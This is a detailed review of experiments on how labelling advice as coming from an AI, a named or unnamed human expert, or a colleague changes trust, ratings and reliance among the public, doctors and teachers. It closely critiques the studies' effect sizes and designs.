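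Participants who saw AI-style advice labelled as a planner's rated its fit and overall quality 0.47 standard deviations higher than participants who saw it unlabelled. This was the most striking effect of a label, but it comes from a descriptive analysis, which the researchers warn against treating as confirmatory evidence. Only about half of the mislabelled group, some 46 people, saw AI-style advice under the planner label. With groups of that size, a rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

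In the main statistical model, correctly labelling the AI-style advice as AI also raised its rating for fit, by 0.33 points on the seven-point scale compared with no label. Wrongly labelling it "planner" or "forum" raised the rating by 0.35. The increases for overall quality were 0.30, which was not statistically significant, and 0.40. Much of the apparent benefit of the expert label could therefore come from having any label at all, as people may dislike advice of unknown origin. Nahar and colleagues' own participants ranked having no label below every kind of authorship label they were asked about.

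In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia and colleagues pooled the three styles to estimate the effect of each label. The planner label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations, overall quality by 0.25 and willingness to follow the advice by 0.21. Trust rose by 0.18, which was not statistically significant. The effects on trust and willingness to follow the advice were nearly the same size, so the results don't show that the label made people rely on the advice without trusting it. The AI label had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

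In the first paper, when advice was labeled as coming from AI, participants also found planner-style advice clearly more readable and less misleading than AI-style advice. When it was labeled as coming from a planner, style affected little except readability. Kapadia and colleagues propose that AI labels encourage people to read critically and expert labels encourage them to defer, as Chaiken's theory would predict.

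This idea is plausible and deserves a proper test, but this experiment provides only weak evidence for it. For the second paper, the researchers tested whether the effect of style depended on the label for seven outcomes and found no sign that it did (all *p* > 0.29). The first paper reports two statistically significant interactions between style and labelling, but the researchers tested 40, and chance alone would produce two on average at the usual 5% threshold.

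The study also can't show whether the expert label caused over-reliance, because the researchers had checked the advice for accuracy. Participants didn't have to act on the advice either. "Reliance" here means they said they would feel comfortable following it if they were in a fictional person's position.

### Adding a person to an AI label

Many companies would rather advertise human involvement than claim that a human wrote everything. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested whether this reassures the public. They showed identical answers to questions about stopping smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux to 1,050 people from about 60 countries, and then to 1,230 people in the UK. They credited the answers to a doctor, an AI, or both together. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had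 edited them, so only the combined label was accurate.

In the first study, participants rated advice attributed to a doctor 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than advice attributed to an AI and 0.29 more reliable than advice attributed to both. They also found it more empathetic. Ratings did not differ between the AI and the combination. The second study found the same pattern, and participants were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought an AI was involved. But when the researchers offered a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, similar shares saved it (19.3% for the doctor, 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the combination), so people were apparently still curious about the AI tool even though they rated its advice lower.

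Reis and colleagues had no unlabelled condition, so their results don't show whether the doctor label raised the ratings or the AI labels lowered them. They interpret the result as a bias against AI. That may be right, but a patient who knows nothing else about the advice isn't necessarily wrong to prefer a doctor's.

Nahar and colleagues used more precise wording and got more complicated results. They gave 505 US adults a short introduction to logical fallacies, then asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery-slope argument. They told one group that a human had written all the comments and another that an AI had. Two more groups read that the author was "human with AI assistance" or "AI with human assistance", and a fifth saw no label.

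The labels made little difference to ratings of sound comments, which averaged 3.84 out of 5. They made a big difference to ratings of fallacious ones:

| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

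Without a label, participants rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. With the human label, the gap shrank to about half a point. As the shortcut theory predicts, the label raised ratings of fallacious comments and left ratings of sound ones unchanged. Participants in the two groups with human-led labels also finished about three minutes sooner, or six seconds less per comment, and were no less confident in their judgements.

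These differences are much larger than those in the other experiments, even though the label included no credentials, which is a reason for caution until someone repeats the study. The participants were also judging anonymous comments and had no decision to make.

Differences in wording help reconcile the two experiments. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study understood "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by an AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas refined by a person. In their second study, Reis and colleagues described the combined source as an AI-supported chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised and supplemented. This description put the AI first, and participants accordingly treated the advice like an AI's. People seem to give credit to whoever they think had the ideas and little to whoever checked them.

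If the same holds for named experts, companies have a bad incentive. Careful review can make AI advice more reliable than faithful imitation of the expert does, but professionals may trust a tool less when it is labeled "reviewed by" the expert than when the label implies that the expert wrote the advice.

### When both sources are experts

A study that compares "a doctor" with "an AI" changes both whether the source is human and whether it has a qualification. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) described both the human and the AI as experts. GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans saw one message, credited to an "expert AI model", a "policy expert" or nobody.

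Reading a message raised support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The difference was not significant, but the interval doesn't rule out a human advantage of nearly three points, a sizeable share of the total effect. Messages with the AI label and messages with no label had almost the same effect.

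Participants doubted the human label more often than the AI one. Of those told that a policy expert had written the message, 89.3% believed the label, compared with 94.6% of those told that an AI had written it. When the researchers excluded the doubters, the estimated human advantage rose to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Disbelief may therefore have hidden part of a small effect, although excluding people after random assignment can also introduce bias. In some of the experiments with teachers, participants also doubted that a human had written the text.

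van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, changed the human adviser's expertise between two experiments. Each had 46 lay participants, who looked at X-rays with a verdict above them, "Fractured" or "Not fractured", and pressed a key to agree or disagree. In the first experiment, the human verdicts supposedly came from other participants. In the second, they came from trained radiologists, and the researchers expected this to widen the gap between human and AI advice.

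The results only partly bore this out. In both experiments, participants took longer over AI verdicts than human ones, by 90 milliseconds when the humans were other participants and 47 when they were radiologists. Agreement didn't depend on the source in the first experiment, but in the second, participants agreed with 92% of the radiologists' correct verdicts on unbroken bones and 88% of the AI's, with no significant difference for broken bones.

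The researchers fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. The results indicated that participants generally wanted slightly more evidence before responding to AI advice, whether they accepted or rejected it. This looks more like caution than rejection, although some of the estimates in the second experiment were uncertain. Participants rejected most of the wrong advice in both experiments, probably because the researchers had chosen the easiest fractures to see.

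### Older work on an adviser's pedigree

In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction With Decision Support Systems* (2007), Madhavan and Wiegmann described human and automated advisers as either novices or experts. From written descriptions alone, people trusted the human expert more than the automated expert, but the automated novice more than the human novice, so the expert label raised trust more for the human adviser. In a second study, participants screened images of luggage with help from these advisers. When the advice was right only 70% of the time, they became less willing to follow the automated expert than the human expert.

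Arkes, Shaffer and Medow came closer to testing named attribution in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007). Participants read about a doctor who diagnosed a patient without a computer aid, with an unspecified aid, or with an aid developed at a prestigious medical centre. They consistently rated the unaided doctor's diagnostic ability highest, even compared with the doctor who used the prestigious centre's aid. However, they were judging the doctor, not the aid's advice.

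In *The Relative Influence of Advice From Human Experts and Statistical Methods on Forecast Adjustments* (2009), Önkal and colleagues gave people identical advice about share prices and credited it to either a human expert or a statistical method. People adjusted their forecasts more when they thought the advice came from the expert. In *Evaluating Expert Advice in Forecasting* (2017), Önkal and colleagues distinguished presumed credibility, which comes from an adviser's status, from experienced credibility, which comes from seeing how accurate the adviser has been. An expert's name can give a new tool only presumed credibility, because users have not yet seen how accurate the tool is.

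Hou and Jung's *Who Is the Expert?* (2021) best explains why this literature seems so contradictory. They led participants to prefer the algorithm in one experiment and the human in another just by changing how they described the two advisers. Participants favoured whichever seemed more competent. This fits the near-tie that Gallegos and colleagues found between an expert AI and a human expert. It also means that many comparisons of "a doctor" with "an AI" are weak evidence of how people react to AI in general.

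### What each experiment varied

The recent experiments differ so much in what they changed that it makes little sense to average their results.

| Study | Stated sources compared | Participants | Was some of the material wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | Chief executive or AI | Employees; general audience | Not scored |
| Haverals and Martin | Named author or GPT-4 | Lay readers; AI models | No right answer |
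| Wiles and colleagues | AI tool, "AI employee" or human subordinate | Managers in their own field | Yes |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Planner, AI, forum or none | US adults | No |
| Reis and colleagues | Doctor, AI or both | General public | No |
| Nahar and colleagues | Human, AI, two mixtures or none | US adults | Yes |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert, expert AI or none | US adults | Not scored |
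| van Maanen and colleagues | AI or other participants; AI or radiologists | Lay participants | Yes |

Only three of these experiments included material that was clearly wrong, and their results differ on whether a human source makes people less critical. The human label made people much worse at judging fallacies, but it made almost no difference to managers looking for errors or to lay people looking at X-rays. Difficulty could be part of the reason, since people have little need to rely on the source when a fracture is visible, whereas even expert annotators often disagree about fallacies. But the managers found their task hard too, with an average score below 0.5. It may matter more that checking documents was part of their job and that the researchers had asked them to do it, an instruction professionals don't get when they use an AI tool in their everyday work.

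### What a real name might change

A member of the public learns from the label "Certified Financial Planner" that the adviser has passed exams they haven't. A teacher learns much less from the label "an expert teacher", because she already has the qualification herself. She can learn more from an educator's name, since she may have read that educator's books, tried the methods and seen how they went. A name could therefore affect professionals more than a generic expert label affects the public.

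Naming the expert could also reduce trust. A teacher may think a particular educator is wrong about fractions, or reject that educator's school of thought, but she can't have these objections to an unnamed expert. An experiment that used only one name would partly measure that person's popularity.

A named educator should be a more believable source than "an expert", because users can look her up and she can complain if the company used her name without asking. But naming her is also a more specific claim, which can be harder to believe. A teacher might readily accept that some expert once reviewed a template, yet doubt that a famous educator has any view on the teacher's particular lesson.

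Andersson and Elmqvist point out that most methods for reducing over-reliance assume that the user has no social tie to the system, and they suspect that such methods could backfire with a colleague's agent. They also cite design workshops on AI copies of managers, which found that more faithful copies could unsettle people instead of reassuring them.

Trust could also change over time. None of the recent experiments followed people through weeks of use, but professionals who keep using a tool will see some of its advice fail. Madhavan and Wiegmann's luggage screeners became less willing to follow the automated expert than the human one when both made the same number of mistakes. If an AI carried a real educator's name, teachers might forgive its errors as they would forgive hers, or they might blame the software and stop believing that she had anything to do with it.

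## Experiments with doctors

Some experiments with doctors come closer to the ideal experiment. In these, practicing doctors judged cases from their own field with the help of advice that was sometimes wrong. The same advice was labeled as coming from either a person or a machine.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Internal and emergency medicine doctors often look at chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them than radiologists do. Participants reviewed eight patients online, and for each one they saw a short history, a chest X-ray that they could enlarge and adjust in a medical viewer, and advice consisting of findings and a diagnosis. Six of the eight diagnoses were right. The other two, chosen at random for each doctor, were wrong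 but came with plausible supporting findings.

The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and told the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both as having a record "on par with experts in the field". Human experts had written all the advice, so the results are about doctors' judgement and don't show how good diagnostic AI is. Although "Dr. S. Johnson" was a named expert, participants had no reason to recognise the name, so it carried no reputation.

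### Rating advice and resisting it

Doctors rated how much they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. On the resulting seven-point scale, radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher when they thought it came from Dr. Johnson. The other doctors rated it 0.22 points higher, which was not statistically significant. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the specialists showed algorithm aversion. However, the difference between these two effects is 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, so it could easily be due to chance.

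The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, but both groups were less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right. The gap was about 40 percentage points for radiologists and about 38 for the other doctors.

| Response to the two wrong diagnoses | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Accepted one | 44.2% | 41.0% |
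| Accepted both | 27.5% | 41.7% |

These shares imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors about 62%. The doctors' final diagnoses may have been wrong more often than that, because the researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the doctor then proposed a different wrong one.

Radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than right advice, yet they still accepted half of the wrong advice. They also rated CHEST-AI lower than Dr. Johnson but did not follow it measurably less. Doctors were less confident when they followed wrong advice, which suggests that many sensed a problem but followed the advice anyway. The study's design may have encouraged this, because doctors could give a low rating with one click but had to supply another diagnosis if they rejected the one offered. The advice also appeared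 alongside the X-ray, before the doctor had formed a view, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that it led doctors to look for features that fitted it.

From ratings alone, the researchers would have concluded that radiologists were wary of AI advice and good at spotting errors. But the study could have missed a moderate effect of the label on diagnoses, because its estimates are too imprecise to rule out an approximately twofold difference between the labels in the odds of a correct diagnosis.

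Doctors may have accepted more wrong advice than the lay participants in van Maanen and colleagues' study because the doctors' cases were harder. Gaube and colleagues deliberately included abnormalities in places that doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart.

### The same X-rays without the errors

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 223 doctors, 106 of them radiologists. They used the same X-rays and labels, but all the advice was correct. Half the cases came with arrows pointing to the abnormality.

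This time the label hardly affected ratings. Gaube and colleagues write in their abstract that doctors rated AI advice higher, but the difference in their main analysis was 0.03 points on a seven-point scale and far from significant. Diagnoses were more accurate with the AI label, by 3.2 percentage points among radiologists and 4.2 among the other doctors. Neither difference was significant on its own, but the advantage was significant in the combined analysis. It was clearest without the arrows; there, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6 times). Radiologists were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses when they thought an AI had advised them.

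The advice in this study was always right, so doctors were accurate whenever they agreed with it. This makes "accuracy" a narrower measure here than in the first study. As with uptake, the measure doesn't show whether the AI label made doctors better at recognising good advice or just more compliant. Greater compliance would have hurt them if any of the advice had been wrong.

Why did the radiologists' preference for the human disappear? Gaube and colleagues first checked whether the new participants knew more about AI or liked it better, and found that they didn't. Their other explanation is that the doctors in the first study had seen the adviser make mistakes, and that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. To test this, they compared how the two samples rated the only kind of advice that both had seen, correct advice without arrows:

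| Stated source | First study, with errors | Second study, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| CHEST-AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Dr. S. Johnson | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Doctors who had also seen wrong advice rated the AI's correct advice lower than doctors who had not, but they did not rate Dr. Johnson's correct advice lower. This pattern fits algorithm aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' original sense, a reaction to watching an algorithm err. However, the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to see errors. They recruited the two samples two years apart, and the second had more experience, averaging about ten years compared with six. They also did not tell doctors in the first study which advice was wrong, so the explanation applies only to those who noticed.

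That explanation also accounts for the ratings but not the accuracy. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were more confident because a doctor may assume an AI examines images differently from a human, which would make its agreement stronger confirmation than a colleague's. This is plausible but untested. They are also confident that the doctors in the second study would have accepted wrong advice too, because the two samples agreed with correct advice at similar rates. That inference is weak, since people who agree equally often with correct advice may differ a lot in how they treat wrong advice.

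An experiment that randomly varied both the label and the presence of errors would settle most of this. An AI tool with a respected expert's name on it will make mistakes, and these results suggest that people might rate its bad advice less harshly because of the name.

### Whether to use advice, and how far to move

Neither X-ray study recorded what doctors thought before they saw the advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* did, so it could separate whether people used the advice from how far they moved. Participants marked an answer on a slider, saw the advice and answered again. The researchers counted people as using the advice (the "activation" step) if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length. They measured the weight on advice (the "integration" step) only for the people who used it.

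The lay participants did four kinds of task. The researchers varied only the stated source of the advice. The advice always came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, and the researchers told everyone it was 80% accurate.

| Task | Expected to do better | Changed answer after "human" advice | Changed answer after "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
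| Recognising cities | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Detecting sarcasm | Humans | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Guessing income from census data | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |

The label detectably affected only the first step, whether people used the advice at all, and always in favour of the kind of adviser they expected to do better. For example, if everyone who moved went halfway towards the advice, the average weight on advice about paintings would be 0.23 for the human label and 0.26 for the AI label, even though people who used the AI's advice gave it no more weight than people who used the human's. One flaw in the measure is that people who were already certain and got advice that agreed with them counted as not using it, because they had no room to move.

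The researchers then gave 37 dermatologists photographs of skin lesions and asked whether they would take a biopsy. The advice came from a real image-recognition model and was right 83% of the time. The dermatologists changed their answers in 29.7% of cases when they thought the advice came from an AI and 29.8% when they thought it came from humans. Their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% either way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, describes the human source as a peer group.

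These near-identical figures are not conclusive because the study included so few dermatologists. The estimates are compatible with the AI label cutting the odds of using advice to roughly a third or raising them nearly fourfold. The pattern that explained the lay results did not reappear, and the estimated effect of believing in the adviser was in the opposite direction, though far from significant. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers, but the changes they did make were no smaller.

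### When the label implies knowledge of the patient

In psychiatry, crediting work to a colleague raised its ratings more clearly. For *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) recruited 83 psychiatrists and residents in Canada, more than half of them residents. They read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation, which the researchers credited to either an AI or the patient's own psychiatrist. Half of the summaries and half of the recommendations were poor. One poor recommendation was to reduce a medication that was working.

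On a five-point scale, participants rated summaries at 3.48 when they thought the psychiatrist had written them and 3.07 when they thought an AI had. The label also affected their ratings of the recommendations, but apparently only the good ones:

| Treatment recommendation | Psychiatrist label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.61 | 3.13 |
| Incorrect | 1.86 | 1.75 |

Participants rated good recommendations 1.75 points higher than bad ones when the label said they came from a psychiatrist, and 1.38 points higher when it said they came from AI. Nahar and colleagues found the reverse with the public, whose ratings rose under a human label mainly when the comment was fallacious. The difference between the two gaps was not significant (*p* = 0.079), so it may be noise. But it makes sense that a trained psychiatrist would recognise a recommendation that contradicts treatment guidelines,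 whoever made it.

Maslej and colleagues had expected participants to prefer the AI. They wondered whether people favoured the human because they were reluctant to criticise a colleague. Residents might feel this reluctance more, but they didn't show a stronger preference for the human. The preference was weaker for questions that required checking the summary against the full note, such as how accurate it was, and stronger for general impressions, such as how useful it was. This fits the idea that people use the source as a shortcut when they aren't looking closely.

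The preference may also be partly reasonable. A psychiatrist who treats a patient has met her and knows things that never reach the notes, so the label implied that the adviser knew more about the patient, as well as being human. Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing advice from a particular colleague with a particular reason to be right. But the participants only rated the advice, and Gaube and colleagues' results with radiologists show how poorly ratings can predict decisions. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found a similar but modest preference in the public's ratings, for a nurse over an AI.

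Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. Some cases came with the doses that other doctors had chosen and some with an AI's recommendation. Seeing the AI's dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with 70 for other doctors' doses, and only the AI's effect was significant. But the AI's doses differed from the other doctors' doses, so participants may have changed their prescriptions more because the AI's advice was further from their own view.

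### Names, training data and endorsements

Studies from 2025 and 2026 add little about source labels. The most suggestive is *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), in which a GPT-4 chatbot imitated the psychologists and other experts who answer readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper. The chatbot could draw on 20 of their published columns. Forty-three mental health clinicians, nearly all psychologists, then compared its answers with the experts' own, with neither labeled.

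The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance, and rated the AI's answers higher on two of three kinds of empathy. But they gave much higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written, averaging 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, compared with 2.93 for answers they attributed to the AI. They preferred the supposed expert's answer about 94% of the time. As with the employees in the chief executive study, though, clinicians may have decided that an expert wrote an answer because they liked it, so a label would probably have a much smaller effect than these gaps suggest.

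Developers' disclosures about a tool may matter less than supporters of disclosure expect. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, gave 420 American family and internal medicine doctors either more or less information about a fictional tool, MedAssist. The extra information had no significant effect on doctors' confidence in their decisions or on how effective they thought the tool was. The doctors answered in 2023 and early 2024, and only about 4% of those invited took part.

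No published experiment seems to have varied whether a named specialist or a medical institution endorsed an AI tool. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, a survey of 756 professionals, gives a hint of what one might find. Sixty per cent said they would adopt AI if official guidelines endorsed it, but only 25% said they would because colleagues had used it successfully. If people behave as they say, a professional body's approval could help a developer more than an individual's name. However, the survey did not ask about famous individuals, and what clinicians say about AI has not reliably predicted what they do with it.

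### Does expertise protect?

Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong advice. The radiologists accepted 50% of wrong diagnoses, while the other doctors accepted 62%. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises another experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

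There is no good evidence that expertise protects against a misleading label. In Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, the AI label was false, and it affected radiologists' ratings at least as much as other doctors'. It didn't detectably change either group's decisions, but the researchers had described CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson as equally accurate, so doctors had little reason to follow one more than the other. These experiments didn't test the kind of misleading label that matters most here, a famous specialist's name on an AI tool, which would imply that the tool's advice is unusually good.

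Doctors may not discover from experience that a label is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, told 105 doctors that an AI had classified 60 imaginary patients as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The drug actually worked equally well for both groups, and the doctors saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered. The doctors still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

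Doctors treated fewer of the "barely sensitive" patients, so they had fewer chances to learn that the drug worked for those patients. Their ratings of the AI's reliability didn't predict how they used the drug. The label described patients, not an adviser, but users of a tool with an expert's name could have the same problem. A doctor who always follows a respected specialist's AI will rarely find out what would have happened if she hadn't.

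*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found signs that experienced clinicians trust AI less than junior ones do. This is sensible because they have less to gain from it. But individual clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations to trust.

### Colleagues who know each other

The paper on the dermatology experiment points out that doctors usually get human advice from a colleague they know and trust, not from an unknown source. This limits how well all of these studies reflect clinical practice, and it affects the short image-reading tasks the most.

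Doctors normally ask a colleague for an opinion after looking at the case themselves, and often only because they are unsure. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* reports interviews in which a few very experienced clinicians described using AI this way, as a second opinion when they couldn't decide. They disagreed about whether it was like asking an expert, a peer or someone less expert than themselves. Participants in Gaube and colleagues' study received advice on every case, whether or not they wanted it, before they had formed their own opinion.

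Whether doctors see the advice before or after making their own diagnosis could make a large difference. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays before seeing an AI's feedback, and wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students. The tasks and measures differ too much to compare this drop directly with the 40-point gap in the chest X-ray study, but committing to an answer first may well make bad advice easier to resist.

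Dr. Johnson's advice was also just a few lines of text, whereas a doctor can ask a colleague how sure she is, mention a symptom she hasn't heard about, and watch her change her mind. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a more realistic experiment, in which doctors worked in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit and changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing an AI's suggestion. The experiment didn't test how they would have responded if the suggestion had come from a consultant they worked with.

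Knowing the adviser could help or hurt a doctor's judgment. A radiologist who knows that a colleague diagnoses pneumonia too often can discount his pneumonia diagnoses and still trust him about broken ribs. Participants couldn't do this with Dr. Johnson, whom they didn't know. But a radiologist may also find it awkward to overrule a colleague she sees regularly, especially a senior one. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to put the names of participants' real colleagues on identical advice, including some that is wrong, and let participants look at each case before seeing the advice.

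## Experiments with teachers, trainee teachers and learners

Nobody seems to have run that experiment with teachers either. But teachers have taken part in a much larger study of wrong advice than any of those with doctors, and distrust of AI can't explain its main result.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 practising teachers across Greece to review a recommended mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with five answers and a list showing which ones were correct. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

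The researchers also varied how good the work was. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was three marks too low. Others saw an exercise with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was three marks too high. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

| Recommended mark | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" | Estimated effect of AI label (95% interval) |
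|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by three marks. If every teacher had either kept it or fully corrected it, the averages for the harsh mark would mean that 46% kept the 5 when it came from a colleague and 53% kept it when it came from an AI. Both figures are surprisingly high, given that teachers only had to count the correct answers.

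Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the remaining error on harsh marks 22% larger. This is the estimated effect of 0.30 divided by the average error of 1.38 under the colleague label. The estimate adjusts for teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, while the unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20, or 14%. The effect was statistically significant whether or not the estimate adjusted for personal characteristics, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

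The "colleague" was unnamed and participants knew nothing else about them, so these results compare human and AI sources in general and do not measure the effect of a name.

### Why distrust doesn't explain the harsh marks

On a scale from −5 to +5, the Greek teachers' belief that AI can grade fairly averaged 0.03, and their willingness to let it grade averaged −1.03. They also rated the AI grader lower than the colleague. But this distrust doesn't fit how they marked, because it would have led them to correct the AI's marks more thoroughly than the colleague's. Simple deference to AI doesn't fit either, because they would then have left more of its lenient marks alone too.

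| If the AI label made teachers… | Error on harsh marks | Error on lenient marks |
|---|---|---|
| distrust the recommended mark | Smaller | Smaller |
| defer to the recommended mark | Larger | Larger |
| mark more strictly in general | Larger | Smaller |
| **Observed result** | **Larger** | **No significant difference** |

The results may best fit stricter marking overall, since the estimated error on lenient marks was slightly smaller under the AI label. Goulas and colleagues also found that the label's effect on the error differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. But stricter marking overall would also produce that difference, because a lower mark is further from 8 and closer to 2.

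The researchers think teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Teachers rated the grader after entering their own mark, and from these ratings the researchers estimate that the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks.

This evidence is weak. A teacher who has just left a mark unchanged has a reason to rate the grader as competent, so the decision may have caused the rating. The paper also reports that teachers thought the AI less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the AI label had its effect by making the grader seem more able.

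Without an unlabelled condition, it is also unclear which label changed teachers' behaviour. They may have treated an AI's harsh mark as the application of a rule, or they may have been especially willing to correct a colleague's unfairness. Either way, teachers' general opinion of AI was a poor predictor of how they used its mark, as it was for the radiologists who rated AI advice lower but did not follow it measurably less.

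The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology. It had no significant effect among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and maths teachers or those less confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as evidence that the people expected to be the most critical users of AI are the most likely to defer to it. But the groups may not really differ, and Goulas and colleagues urge caution because some estimates overlap.

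The task was also much easier than real marking, where teachers aren't given a list of correct answers. And because the recommended mark was always wrong, the experiment couldn't show whether either label helped teachers tell good marks from bad ones. The same researchers have registered a trial that could show this. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) plan to measure how often teachers accept AI advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

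When teachers only rate advice, they seem to prefer a human source. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Mertens and others in which teachers read AI-written feedback with randomly assigned labels. They rated it less credible, useful and fair when the label said AI, and 73% preferred the message supposedly from a teacher.

Teachers' preferences can be more mixed without labels. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers compared unlabelled scores for ten samples of students' design work. The teaching assistants' score had the most agreement on six samples, the AI's on four, and a hybrid score on none.

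### Trainee teachers guess who wrote their feedback

People given unlabelled advice may still form beliefs about who wrote it. Jacobsen and colleagues studied these beliefs in 273 trainee teachers at a German university. The trainees read feedback on a learning goal for a lesson about Pythagoras' theorem. The goal contained three deliberate mistakes, including combining several goals in a single sentence.

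Each trainee received one of 30 feedback messages at random. Education specialists and teachers had written ten of them, students near the end of a teaching degree had written ten, and ChatGPT-4 had generated ten, all from the same written instructions. The trainees didn't know the source. They guessed it, rated the feedback and then rewrote the learning goal.

They correctly identified 46% of the peer feedback, 40% of the expert feedback and 36% of the AI feedback, when guessing at random would give 33%. Their ratings of usefulness, on a scale from 1 to 10, depended greatly on whether one sorts them by the true source or the guessed one:

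| Source | Average usefulness, by true source | Average usefulness, by guessed source |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.52 | 5.87 |
| Expert | 7.24 | 7.91 |
| Peer | 5.98 | 7.00 |

AI feedback therefore got the highest average rating, while feedback that trainees thought was from an AI got the lowest.

The researchers randomised the true source, so apart from chance, the differences in the first column of ratings come from the messages. They don't show the effect of a label, because the texts differed. Peers usually pointed out only one mistake and wrote about 130 words on average, compared with 234 for the AI and 249 for the experts.

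The trainees guessed the source themselves, so those ratings show only a correlation. As with the employees who judged their chief executive's answers, trainees may have guessed "expert" because they found the feedback useful.

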